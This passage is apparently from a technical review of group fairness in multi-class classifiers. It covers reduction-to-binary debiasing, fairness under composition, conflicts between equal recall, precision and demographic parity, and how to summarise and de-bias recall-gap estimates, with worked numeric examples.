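Alabdulmohsin, Schrouff and Koyejo (2022), in *A Reduction to Binary Approach for Debiasing Multiclass Datasets*, show and measure a similar failure for demographic parity. They correct the training labels before training a classifier. Each person has a probability for each class, and parity requires the average probability for each class to be the same in every group. They measure bias as the largest gap between groups in any class's average probability.

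Their example has three people and three classes. The first four columns below come from it, and the last shows the closest valid probabilities that satisfy parity exactly, rounded to two decimals.

| Person | Original | Each class balanced separately | Rescaled to sum to 1 | Balanced jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (group a) | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0 | 1 / 0.50 / 0 | 0.67 / 0.33 / 0 | 0.68 / 0.32 / 0 |
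| 2 (group b) | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.50 / 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.20 / 0.40 | 0.45 / 0.16 / 0.38 |
| 3 (group a) | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.23 / 0 / 0.77 |
| Average in group a | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.33 / 0.17 / 0.50 | 0.45 / 0.16 / 0.38 |
| Largest gap between groups | 0.75 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

Balancing each class separately removes the gap, but the three people's scores now add up to 1.5, 1.25 and 1, so they are not probabilities. Dividing each person's scores by their total lowers person 1's scores by a third and person 2's by a fifth, and leaves person 3's unchanged. The group averages then differ again, by up to 0.10.

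Rescaling does not change which class has a person's highest score, because it divides all of that person's scores by the same number. Choosing the highest score can separately introduce bias, even when the groups' average scores match. Suppose everyone in group a has a probability of 0.6 for class 1 and 0.4 for class 2. In group b, 60% of people are certain to be in class 1 and 40% are certain to be in class 2. The averages are identical, but choosing the more probable class puts all of group a in class 1 and only 60% of group b.

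### Alternating separate and joint corrections

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' repair, called reduction-to-binary, looks for the probabilities closest to the original ones that satisfy two conditions. The gap in each class must be within a chosen tolerance, and each person's probabilities must be valid and sum to 1. The method repeats three steps:

1. Correct each class separately, keeping every score between 0 and 1.
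2. Calculate how far each person's total is from 1, and spread the adjustment equally over all classes.
3. Record the differences between the results of steps 1 and 2, and use them to shift the targets for the next round.

Step 2 subtracts instead of dividing. In the example, person 1 has an excess of 0.5 and loses about 0.17 in each class, person 2 loses about 0.08 in each, and person 3 loses nothing. The average in each group falls by 0.08, so parity still holds. However, person 1's score for class 3 is now −0.17, which is not a valid probability. Satisfying both conditions at once requires the later rounds, and about 50 were usually enough in the experiments.

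Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that the procedure reaches the best solution. They also bound the bias of a classifier trained on the corrected labels. The bound is the tolerance plus terms that are small if the classifier reproduces the corrected group averages, is not too complex, and has enough training examples from every group. The last term is proportional to √(log(2KG/δ)/n), where n is the size of the smallest group and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, so halving this term requires the smallest group to be four times as large.

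This guarantee covers average probabilities. It would extend to the assigned classes if the system drew each person's class at random according to those probabilities, but not if it always chose the most probable one.

### Separate corrections in practice

The experiments compared this method with correcting each class separately and then rescaling. In one test on artificial data, correcting each class separately reduced the bias in the training labels to less than 1 percentage point, but rescaling then raised it to over 22 points.

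The results on real data were less dramatic. The first task was to predict which of 16 levels of education a person in the Adult census records had, with men and women as the groups. The second was to predict the mix of 80 kinds of object in 22,616 photographs, grouped by whether the caption mentioned a man or a woman. The third was to predict 27 skin conditions from images, with groups defined by age and sex. For the first two, the researchers also made more biased versions by replacing about half of the labels with one determined by the group. The table gives the remaining demographic parity gap in percentage points, followed by accuracy in percent. The separate corrections use a method called optimized score transformation.

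| Task | No correction | Separate correction | Reduction-to-binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education, random forest | 3.8 / 42.6 | 3.7 / 42.6 | 2.2 / 42.5 |
| Education, nearest neighbours | 4.7 / 35.5 | 4.5 / 35.3 | 2.1 / 35.5 |
| Education with added bias, random forest | 22.8 / 42.0 | 1.7 / 34.1 | 1.0 / 34.0 |
| Education with added bias, nearest neighbours | 26.5 / 34.9 | 2.9 / 30.2 | 1.1 / 31.1 |
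| Photographs | 2.6 / 40.4 | 2.2 / 39.8 | 2.4 / 41.3 |
| Photographs with added bias | 4.0 / 43.8 | 0.7 / 42.5 | 1.1 / 48.1 |
| Skin conditions | 11.1 / 58.6 | 5.1 / 58.5 | 5.0 / 59.1 |

Reduction-to-binary left smaller gaps than the separate correction in the education data, but the two did about equally well on photographs and skin conditions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues were surprised to find the separate correction competitive in most settings.

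Their explanation is that separate corrections may behave like random noise. Some people's totals are above 1 and others below, so the adjustments nearly cancel in a large group. If so, the chance that rescaling moves any class average by more than ε is at most the sum over groups of 2 exp(−ε²n/2K²), where n is the group's size.

This bound is too weak to explain the results. With 16 classes and two equal groups, ruling out a shift of more than 1 percentage point with 95% confidence would take about 22 million people per group, far more than the Adult data contains. The argument also assumes that rescaling subtracts the excess equally from all classes, which preserves exact parity anyway. The argument suggests why separate corrections can work, but a developer still has to measure the bias after rescaling.

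### Evidence on equal recall

All these results concern demographic parity. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues say their method cannot handle criteria such as equalized odds, because it changes the labels before there is a classifier whose mistakes could be compared. It cannot handle equal recall for the same reason.

On the original data, correcting for parity did not noticeably widen the difference in overall error between the groups. On the education data with added bias, it widened the difference from 7.6 to 49.8 points for the random forest. But the test labels also contained the added bias, so a classifier that ignored this bias would appear to make more mistakes in one group.

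No one seems to have published an equivalent test of equal recall with highest-score selection. The closest work is *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* (Atwood, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which studies moderation systems that hide a comment if any of several classifiers flags it, for instance as toxic or insulting. The paper's criterion is that the system should hide the same share of acceptable comments in every group, which amounts to equal recall for the class "acceptable".

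Here too, classifiers that are each fair can combine into an unfair system. If two classifiers each wrongly flag 10% of every group's acceptable comments, the system hides 10% of a group's acceptable comments when both flag the same ones and 20% when they flag different ones. Atwood and colleagues prove that the combined system is also fair if no two classifiers ever flag the same comment and each has equal false positive rates across groups among comments that are acceptable by every criterion. They acknowledge that the no-overlap assumption is strong, since a comment can easily be both toxic and insulting.

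In experiments on a public set of online comments, Atwood and colleagues combined three classifiers and measured fairness for four groups. At any given level of fairness, correcting the three classifiers gave better performance than training and correcting a single classifier for the combined decision. On a real system that enforces product policies, their method cut the ratio of a minority group's false positive rate to the baseline group's by 35% for one group and 17% for another, while a summary measure of precision and recall fell by 4%. They also cite *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) for the finding that fair components may be enough to improve a whole system, though nothing guarantees it. These results don't show what happens when classes compete for the highest score, because the moderation system never has to choose between classifiers that both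 return yes.

### Fairness under composition

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, give a general theory of such failures. In their main example, a job advertiser and a household-goods advertiser compete for a single slot on a web page. Each uses a fair classifier to decide whom to bid for, and a tie-breaking rule picks the winner when both bid. Let p be the chance that the job advertiser bids for a person, p′ the chance that the other one does, and B the chance that the job ad wins if both bid. If the two decisions are independent, the person sees the job ad with probability

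p − p × p′ × (1 − B).

Equal opportunity for the job classifier makes the average of p equal across groups of qualified people, but it does not equalise the amount subtracted, which corresponds to the members that class 1 lost to class 2. Dwork and Ilvento prove that two fair classifiers can combine unfairly whenever the tie-breaking rule favours one group more, or the people both advertisers want make up a larger share of one group. The proof does not show that such classifiers are common, but Dwork and Ilvento cite studies that observed the effect in real advertising.

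Choosing the class with the highest score is a tie-breaking rule of this kind, except that it must also choose a class when no classifier accepts the person. Dwork and Ilvento identify a case in which the combination stays fair, but it requires being qualified for one task to be unrelated to being qualified for the other. Classes in a single decision never meet this condition, because belonging to one rules out belonging to another.

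They also suggest a simple repair, picking one task at random with the same probabilities for everyone and running only that task's classifier. This preserves equal opportunity, but fewer people get a positive result. If there were three classes, each equally likely to be picked, a recall of 80% would fall to about 27% in both groups, and many people would receive no class.

Adjusting one classifier to compensate for its rivals can also fail to help the people it was losing to them. If the job advertiser notices that too few women see its ad and bids more for women in general, it may reach more women without children but still lose every new mother to the household-goods advertiser. Similarly, an engineer could restore equal recall for class 1 by lowering its cut-off in group b, but members of class 1 who score much higher for class 2 would still be misclassified.

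Components that look unfair can also combine into a fair system, so testing them separately doesn't show whether the whole system is fair. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and recommends analysing the whole system. Reducing bias may not require changing every component. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports reducing bias in the output of a document-retrieval pipeline by changing only the component that reorders the documents.

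The direct solution for a K-class decision is to apply the constraints to the final choice. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) does this for demographic parity by shifting the scores for all classes together before choosing the highest. Zhang and colleagues constrain a single classifier on all classes at once, as does *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*.

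### When no class has to win

In a multi-label task, a person can have several labels or none. *SimFair* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an applicant who may receive offers for several jobs. The classifiers it considers calculate a probability for each label and assign every label whose probability is at least 0.5, so a high probability for one job does not prevent an offer for another. If the system recognises 80% of the people in each group who deserve job A, the final recall for job A is also 80% in each group. Equal recall for each label is therefore preserved.

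The guarantee doesn't extend to combinations of labels. Suppose each group has 100 people who deserve both jobs, and the system offers job A to 80 people in each group and job B to 80. In group a, the same 80 people get both offers. In group b, the 20 people not offered job A are different from the 20 not offered job B, so only 60 get both offers.

Liu and colleagues criticise label-by-label treatment for ignoring such correlations and define equal opportunity for people who truly have a chosen combination of labels. Because few people may share the chosen combination, their training method also counts people with similar labels, giving them less weight the more their labels differ from that combination.

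## Equal recall together with equal precision or equal selection rates

A lender or hospital that has equalised recall in every class may also want equal precision or equal selection rates. Equal precision makes each label equally reliable in every group, and equal selection rates, or demographic parity, place the same share of every group in each class. With two classes, well-known impossibility results rule out most such combinations when base rates differ. With three or more, equal recall in every class is compatible with either equal precision or equal selection rates, but not with both.

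### The conflict with two classes

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that the label was equally precise in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. In any group,

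false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall.

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Chouldechova used records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, in which 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and recall, these base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was larger, partly because the COMPAS risk score also had higher recall for black defendants.

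The formula allows an exception when base rates differ, because a classifier that makes no false positives has a precision of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group. But if it misses any positives, its precision for the other class still depends on the base rate. Equal error rates and equal precision in both classes therefore require equal base rates, a perfect classifier, or one that is always wrong.

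Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores instead of labels. They considered three conditions. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of the outcome in every group, and likewise for other scores. People who have the outcome should have the same average score in every group, and so should people who don't have it. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

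The original equal opportunity criterion avoids the conflict because it does not constrain the false positive rate. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that it is compatible with equal precision when base rates differ, but false positive rates must then be unequal. In the earlier loan example, recall is 80% and precision 92% in group a. To match both in group b, the lender would have to approve 160 repayers and only about 13 of the 300 defaulters. At the cut-off that gives 80% recall in group b, the lender approves 60 defaulters, so it would need a score that separates repayers from defaulters much better.

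Allowing small gaps also helps. Bell (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, shows that many models come close to equal error rates and equal precision when base rates differ moderately. For example, if two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, recall of 78% and 82%, and precision of 82% and 78%, their false positive rates are 17% and 15%, so no gap in recall, precision or false positive rate exceeds 4 points. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that near-equality on all their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The two results are consistent because "nearly equal" base rates can differ by 10 points. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, add demographic parity to the conditions and search for the adjustment to a classifier's predictions that comes closest to satisfying them all.

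*Maximal Fairness* (2023) shows which of seven fairness criteria can hold at the same time when there are two classes and two groups. It finds twelve combinations to which none of the other criteria can be added, and each contains at most three criteria. It leaves the multi-class case open.

### Equal precision with three classes

Grazioso and colleagues extend equal precision to every class by requiring, for every class k and every pair of groups a and b,

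P(truly k | predicted k, group a) = P(truly k | predicted k, group b).

With two classes, per-class equal opportunity is the same as equalized odds, so it conflicts with this condition whenever base rates differ and the classifier is imperfect. The conflict can disappear with three classes, as in the following invented credit model, where each group has 100 applicants.

| True tier | Group a: prime / subprime / rejected | Total in a | Group b: prime / subprime / rejected | Total in b |
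|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | 32 / 4 / 4 | 40 | 16 / 2 / 2 | 20 |
| Subprime | 4 / 24 / 2 | 30 | 2 / 32 / 6 | 40 |
| Reject | 4 / 2 / 24 | 30 | 2 / 6 / 32 | 40 |
| All applicants | 40 / 30 / 30 | 100 | 20 / 40 / 40 | 100 |

Recall is 80% for every tier in both groups: 32 out of 40, 24 out of 30 and 24 out of 30 in group a, and 16 out of 20, 32 out of 40 and 32 out of 40 in group b. Mistakes between any two tiers are equally common in both directions, so each column total equals the corresponding row total, and precision is also 80% for every tier in both groups. The groups still have quite different base rates.

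With two classes, everyone the classifier misses in one class becomes a false positive in the other, so the two recalls and the base rate determine precision. With three classes, equal recall does not determine which wrong class a missed person is assigned to. In the model above, group b has fewer true prime applicants, so its precision for prime stays at 80% only if fewer people from the other tiers are classified as prime. The model achieves this by confusing subprime and reject with each other more often in group b.

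Chouldechova's formula still applies to each tier's one-versus-rest table. For prime, the false positive rate is 8 out of 60 (13%) in group a and 4 out of 80 (5%) in group b. Equal recall and equal precision therefore rule out one-versus-rest equalized odds for any class whose base rate differs between the groups, unless the classifier has no false positives or zero recall for that class.

Even so, if recall and precision are both 80% for every tier, no tier can contain more than half of a group. Suppose that in a group of 100 applicants, 60 were truly prime, 20 subprime and 20 reject. The model would correctly label 48 of the prime applicants. Precision for prime would fall to 80% only if 12 other applicants were also labelled prime, but the model would misclassify only 8 of the 40 applicants in the other tiers. Precision for prime would therefore be at least 48 out of 56, or about 86%.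 With two classes, the same limit would force each class to contain exactly half of every group, so base rates would again have to be equal.

The model treats the two groups differently even though its recall and precision are the same for both. It rejects 2 of the 30 true subprime applicants in group a (7%) and 6 of the 40 in group b (15%), and it classifies 13% of those in group a and 5% of those in group b as prime. A true subprime applicant is therefore more than twice as likely to be refused a loan in group b as in group a.

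### Precision and full equalized odds

The applicants' different chances of rejection violate full equalized odds, which does conflict with equal reliability under fairly general conditions. Grazioso and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 4 for sufficiency, which requires people with the same predicted class to have the same mix of true classes in every group. Sufficiency is stronger than equal precision, which concerns only the share who truly belong to the predicted class.

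The proposition has two conditions. First, base rates must depend on the group. Second, for a group whose base rates differ from those of the whole population, there must be a class j that the classifier assigns to some of the group's members and to some members of every true class. Full equalized odds and sufficiency then cannot both hold. If they did, Bayes' rule would give, for every true class k,

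group's base rate for k / population's base rate for k = group's share placed in j / population's share placed in j.

The right-hand side does not depend on k, so every class would be more or less common in the group by the same factor. Because base rates add up to 1, that factor must be 1, which contradicts the first condition.

The credit model meets the proposition's conditions, since it places some applicants from every true tier in every predicted tier. It satisfies neither sufficiency nor full equalized odds. Sufficiency fails, for example, because 13% of the group a members it places in subprime are truly prime, compared with 5% in group b. Given that failure, the proposition alone does not show that full equalized odds had to fail here.

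If the model had the same conditional confusion matrix in both groups, its precision for prime would have to be higher in group a. Prime is twice as common there as in group b, so correct prime labels would also be twice as common. Wrong prime labels come from subprime and reject applicants, who are less common in group a. If group b had group a's conditional confusion matrix, precision for prime would be 80% in group a and 60% in group b. With any number of classes, if the matrix is the same in both groups and every kind of mistake occurs, precision differs for the class whose base rate rises by the largest factor from one group to the other.

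The second condition of Proposition 4 matters because some imperfect predictors satisfy both criteria. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, construct one from three coin tosses. The true class is the exact sequence of heads and tails, which has eight possible values, and the prediction is only the number of heads. Heads has a probability of 1/2 in one group and 1/4 in the other, so base rates differ. The sequence determines the number of heads in the same way in both groups, so full equalized odds holds. Sufficiency also holds, because sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely within each group. For example, among people with two heads, each of the three possible sequences has a probability of 1/3 in both groups. No prediction here covers all eight true classes, so the proposition doesn't apply.

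### Equal selection rates

Per-class equal opportunity can also hold together with demographic parity. Take the same base rates and the same recall of 80%, but redirect the mistakes:

| True tier | Group a: prime / subprime / rejected | Group b: prime / subprime / rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Prime | 32 / 4 / 4 | 16 / 2 / 2 |
| Subprime | 0 / 24 / 6 | 8 / 32 / 0 |
| Reject | 0 / 6 / 24 | 8 / 0 / 32 |
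| All applicants | 32 / 34 / 34 | 32 / 34 / 34 |

The model reaches parity by promoting to prime every subprime and reject applicant it misses in group b, and none of those it misses in group a. A prime label is then always correct in group a and correct half the time in group b. This follows from

precision = recall × base rate / share placed in the class.

If recall and selection rates for a class are equal across groups, precision in each group is proportional to the base rate. So when the base rate differs between groups, recall, precision and selection rates cannot all be equal unless recall for that class is zero. This holds for any number of classes.

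A common recall of 80% is also the highest that parity allows with these base rates. At 90%, the model would correctly place 36 people from group a in prime. From group b, it would correctly place 18 people in prime and could add at most the 8 it misclassifies from the other tiers, for a total of 26, which is fewer than the 36 from group a.

Combining parity with full equalized odds is harder. If both groups have the same conditional confusion matrix M, subtracting their selection rates shows that parity requires, for every predicted class k,

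sum over all j of (difference in base rates for j) × M(j, k) = 0.

With more than two classes, the terms can cancel even if base rates differ and the predictions are informative. Suppose a model recognises prime applicants fairly well but cannot tell subprime from reject, so that those two rows of the matrix are identical:

| True tier | Chance of prime / subprime / rejection | Applicants in group a | Applicants in group b |
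|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | 80% / 10% / 10% | 40 | 40 |
| Subprime | 10% / 50% / 40% | 40 | 20 |
| Reject | 10% / 50% / 40% | 20 | 40 |

The groups differ only in how they divide between subprime and reject, which does not affect this model's predictions. In each group, it places 38 applicants in prime, 34 in subprime and 28 in reject, so full equalized odds and parity both hold.

Grazioso and colleagues' Propositions 2 and 3 give the general rule, assuming that base rates differ and that predictions are related to the true classes. Under Proposition 2, the two criteria cannot both hold if the sum above does not cancel for some group, compared with the whole population. Under Proposition 3, they both hold exactly when the sum cancels for every group and the matrix has a rank between 2 and K − 1. The rank is the number of rows left after removing those that are weighted combinations of the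 others. A rank of 1 would mean that all rows are identical and the predictions carry no information, while a rank of K would make it impossible for the sum to cancel. With two classes, no rank meets this condition.

The rows don't have to be identical. A triage model could treat urgent patients as if they were an equal mixture of emergency and routine ones. It would then have the same selection rates in two groups if one had a smaller share of urgent patients and emergency and routine patients made up the difference equally.

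### Building such a classifier

Grazioso and colleagues consider such coexistence "exceedingly rare" in practice. Differences in base rates come from the population, whereas the confusion matrix depends on the data, the type of model and even the random numbers used in training, so the two would match exactly only by chance.

The criteria are easier to satisfy together approximately, but this depends on the model being poor at some distinctions. In the last credit example, recall for subprime and recall for reject add up to only 90%, and the sum cannot exceed 100% while the two rows are identical. If a better model recognised 80% of each tier and wrongly placed 10% in each of the other tiers, the gap between the groups' selection rates would grow from zero to 14 points for both subprime and reject. To keep selection rates equal, a developer would have to give up some of that improvement or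 treat the groups differently.

Achieving equal recall with equal precision requires the developer to control the mistakes separately in each group, though the model doesn't have to confuse two classes completely. Suppose the model first treats group b as it treats group a, and precision for prime in group b is 60%. Raising it to 80% means removing about 7 of the 11 wrong prime labels while keeping all 16 correct ones. Removing labels at random would also remove correct ones and lower recall, so the developer needs better information about who in group b is truly prime. To keep recall for subprime and reject at exactly 80%, the model would have to move the 7 people who lost the prime label to another wrong tier. Some subprime applicants would go from an undeserved prime loan to a wrongful rejection, even if the new information were good enough to place them correctly.

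## Many recall gaps in one number, estimated from few cases

An audit of a K-class classifier produces K recall gaps for each pair of groups, so comparing women and men across 28 occupations gives 28 gaps. Researchers usually reduce these to one number so that they can compare models or apply a threshold. Whether a classifier looks fair can depend on which summary they choose. When groups are small, sampling error makes all the usual summaries too large.

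### Mean, root mean square and maximum

Write d_k for the recall gap in class k, as a fraction, so that 0.5 means 50 percentage points. The three most common summaries are:

mean = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_K) / K

root mean square = √((d_1² + d_2² + … + d_K²) / K)

maximum = the largest of d_1, d_2, …, d_K

Suppose a classifier has a gap of 0.5 in one of 28 occupations and no gap in the others. The mean gap is 0.5/28, or 0.018, the root mean square is 0.5/√28, or 0.094, and the maximum is 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.1, the classifier passes on the mean and the root mean square but fails badly on the maximum.

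Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, point out that all three belong to one family, the generalised mean:

((d_1^p + d_2^p + … + d_K^p) / K)^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 gives the mean, setting it to 2 gives the root mean square, and letting it grow without limit gives the maximum. Larger values of p give more weight to large gaps, so the mean is never above the root mean square, which is never above the maximum. The maximum is at most √K times the root mean square. If all we know is that the root mean square over 28 classes is 0.094, the largest gap could be anywhere from 0.094 to about 0.5.

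Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, applied the root mean square to the occupation data because they cared more about large gaps than small ones, and they also reported the maximum. Their unmodified classifier had a root mean square gender gap of 0.173 and a maximum of 0.511, so a single occupation contributed about 31% of the sum of squares. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. One of their training methods lowered the root mean square from 0.173 to 0.169 but raised the maximum from 0.511 to 0.512. These changes are too small to matter, but reporting only the root mean square would have shown an improvement.

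Shen and colleagues also use the root mean square. They trace it to De-Arteaga and colleagues, while Han and colleagues credit Romanov's paper. *BLIND* (2022) reports both the root mean square and the sum of the gaps. The sum is K times the mean, so it isn't comparable between tasks with different numbers of classes. For example, 28 gaps of 0.02 have a larger sum (0.56) than three gaps of 0.1 (0.3).

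### The case for the maximum

Per-class equal opportunity must hold for every class, and when an auditor allows a tolerance, only the maximum gap preserves this requirement. If the largest gap is below 0.05, all the others are too. A mean below 0.05 does not guarantee this, because enough classes with no gap can lower the mean below 0.05 however large the gap is in another class.

Grazioso and colleagues justify using the largest gap by appealing to John Rawls's principle of judging a system by how it treats the most disadvantaged. This principle supports looking at the worst case, but not necessarily at the largest gap. Han and colleagues instead associate Rawls with the recall of the worst-off group. If recall is 90% in one group and 60% in another, the gap is 30 percentage points. Lowering both to 50% removes the gap but leaves the worst-off group worse off. An auditor persuaded by Rawls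 should report the lowest recall alongside the largest gap.

### Gaps that come from noise

The main argument against the maximum is that it picks out whichever class the sample misrepresents most. Suppose the true recall is 0.7 for every class in both groups, and the test set has 30 true members of each class in each group. The standard error of one group's recall is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30), or 0.084, and the standard error of the difference between the two groups' recalls is √2 times that, or 0.118. If the errors are roughly normal and independent, the largest of the 28 classes' absolute differences averages 2.30 standard errors, or 0.27, even though the classifier has no true gaps.

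The other summaries have the same problem. The table gives approximate averages for a test set of this size under three assumptions about the true gaps.

| True gaps in 28 classes | Mean: true / measured | Root mean square: true / measured | Maximum: true / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0.09 | 0 / 0.12 | 0 / 0.27 |
| 0.5 in one class | 0.02 / 0.11 | 0.09 / 0.15 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 0.1 in every class | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.34 |

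Noise adds most to the maximum in absolute terms, but the maximum also best distinguishes one severe gap from none. It rises from 0.27 with no gap to 0.50 with one severe gap, while the mean rises only from 0.09 to 0.11. The mean and the root mean square are more sensitive to small gaps spread over all the classes. Noise is therefore a reason to compare the maximum with what chance would produce, rather than to drop it. In this example, chance alone pushes the maximum above about 0.37 only 5% of the time.

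An auditor can find such a threshold for real data by randomly shuffling the group labels within each true class, keeping the predictions unchanged, and recalculating the largest gap, then repeating this several thousand times. If few shuffles produce a gap as large as the largest gap observed in the original data, chance is a poor explanation for the observed gap.

A larger test set also helps, but slowly. It would need nearly 900 true members of every class in each group to bring the average maximum gap due to chance down to 0.05. The test portion of the occupation data contains only about 350 rappers, both genders combined.

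### Upward bias and its correction

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem for summaries over groups instead of classes. In both cases, the upward bias arises because absolute and squared differences count both positive and negative random errors in recall as disparity, so on average the errors add to the total instead of cancelling. They prove the bias for several summaries, and they found it in all six they examined in simulations that divided about 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups.

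Comparisons of the largest gap can therefore mislead. When people are spread evenly across groups, an attribute with more groups appears to have larger disparities even if the true variation is the same. Likewise, with 30 members per group in each class and no true gaps, the largest gap averages 0.16 for a three-class model and 0.27 for a 28-class model. Averaging over folds doesn't remove this bias. Grazioso and colleagues average the largest gap over ten folds, so each value comes from a tenth of the data, where standard errors are about three times as large as in the pooled predictions.

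For the variance of recall across groups, Lum and colleagues give the exact size of the bias:

expected variance of measured recalls = variance of true recalls + average squared standard error.

Their correction subtracts an estimate of the last term, and sets the result to zero if it would be negative. The method goes back to the statistician William Cochran in 1954. With two groups, the variance is half the squared gap, so the same correction works for the root mean square over classes:

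corrected root mean square = √(measured root mean square² − average squared standard error of the gaps).

In the second row of the table, the measured mean square is about 0.0228 and the average squared standard error is 0.0139. The difference is 0.0089, and its square root is 0.094, the true value. This is a practical advantage of the root mean square over the maximum, which has no equally simple formula.

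Confidence intervals need a further correction. They are often computed with the bootstrap, which resamples the test data with replacement and recalculates the summary each time. Each resample contains the original sampling error plus a second round of it, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice as much. They tested this with 5,000 people in 100 groups by counting how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance.

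| True performance and group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal performance, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal performance, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal performance, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction changed the conclusion for a classifier that Lum and colleagues trained to predict high incomes in the Adult census data. They measured how its recall varied across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, which suggested clear disparities, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The data were therefore not enough to establish a difference in recall, though one may still exist.

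The correction is least reliable for groups with few true members, where it matters most. It estimates a group's squared standard error as recall × (1 − recall) / n, where n is the number of true members. This estimate is zero whenever the measured recall is 0% or 100%. With three members and a true recall of 70%, that happens 37% of the time, and one of the noisiest recalls in the audit is then counted as having no error.

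### From training data to new data

Sampling error makes a fixed classifier look less fair than it is. Training can have the opposite effect, because a model fitted to its training data may have smaller recall gaps among the people in that data than among everyone else.

Romanov and colleagues saw this with 28 occupations when they trained a model on biographies without names or pronouns, using a penalty meant to reduce disparities. The model's root mean square gender gap was 0.05 on the training data and 0.112 on the test data. It used more than 11,000 distinct words, which gave it ample capacity to memorise. Standard remedies for overfitting reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Some of the difference may also be noise, which inflates the root mean square gap more in a smaller test set.

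Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) study this effect systematically in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They define the fairness generalisation error as the expected disparity in a new sample minus the disparity in the training sample. Because the two samples are the same size, sampling error inflates both disparities, and the difference between them isolates the effect of fitting. On the COMPAS data, with gender as the protected attribute, they found this error for ordinary training and for three methods designed to improve fairness, especially with few training examples. Some of these methods reduced the error slightly, while others increased it, in some cases doubling it.

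Laakom and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the error. For equalized odds, the bound depends on how much can be inferred about the training data from the trained model, and on the size of the smallest cell, where a cell is the members of one group who truly belong to one class. A large dataset therefore does little to guarantee a small error if one cell is nearly empty.

Their analysis mostly concerns two classes, but they extend it to more by comparing the groups' whole confusion matrices. For each true class, they add up the absolute differences between the two groups' rows and halve the total, and then they sum over the true classes. Replacing one person in the data changes this measure by at most

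2 / (size of the smallest cell + 2).

The bound's formula does not include the number of classes, K, so it has the same form for any K. K still matters in practice because more classes leave fewer people in each cell. If 10,000 people are spread evenly across two groups and all classes, each cell has 2,500 people with two classes but only about 179 with 28. One person can therefore shift the measure about 14 times as much with 28 classes as with two. The result covers only two groups, and Laakom and colleagues leave larger numbers of groups to future work.

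Grazioso and colleagues (2026) warn that a near-zero disparity in a sample does not rule out hidden discrimination. The same caution applies when a developer picks the fairest of many models on a validation set, or adjusts a finished classifier's predictions to fit one sample. In both cases, the developer should make the final measurement on people whose data were not used for the selection or adjustment.

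### More groups and their intersections

With K classes and G groups, an audit has K × G recalls. These give K recall gaps for each of the G(G − 1)/2 pairs of groups. Both numbers grow quickly when groups are combinations of attributes. The table uses the 28 occupations and the 99,335 test biographies. For illustration, it assumes that an auditor knows everyone's ethnicity and age and that the groups are equally large.

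| Groups | G | Recalls | Recall gaps | Average members per cell | Rappers per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two genders | 2 | 56 | 28 | 1,774 | 176 |
| Gender and five ethnic groups | 10 | 280 | 1,260 | 355 | 35 |
| Gender, ethnicity and eight age bands | 80 | 2,240 | 88,480 | 44 | 4 |

Real groups are less even in size. In the Adult data, Lum and colleagues found that many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person.

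Leaving out intersections can also hide gaps in recall. Suppose that four groups are of equal size, and that recall for some class is 80% for white men and black women but 60% for black men and white women. Recall is then 70% for men, for women, for black people and for white people, so separate audits by sex and by race show no gap, although the intersections differ by 20 percentage points. Grazioso and colleagues therefore treat every combination of attributes as a separate group, but acknowledge that many of these groups may be too small for reliable estimates. Michael Kearns and others, whose work they describe, weight each group's disparity by the group's size. This reduces the influence of noise, but severe mistreatment of a very small group then barely affects the result.

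With more than two groups, researchers must also summarize recall differences across groups. Some subtract the lowest recall from the highest. Others measure how far each group's recall is from the average, which gives half the highest-minus-lowest figure when there are two groups of equal size.

The order of the steps also matters. Han and colleagues summarise over groups within each class, then over classes. If an auditor instead averages each group's recalls over all classes before comparing groups, gaps in opposite directions cancel, as they do in Purificato and colleagues' "overall accuracy equality".

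### What fairness software calculates

Software packages differ on these questions. The last column of the table shows the result each would give for two groups and 28 classes, with a recall gap of 0.5 in one class and none in the others.

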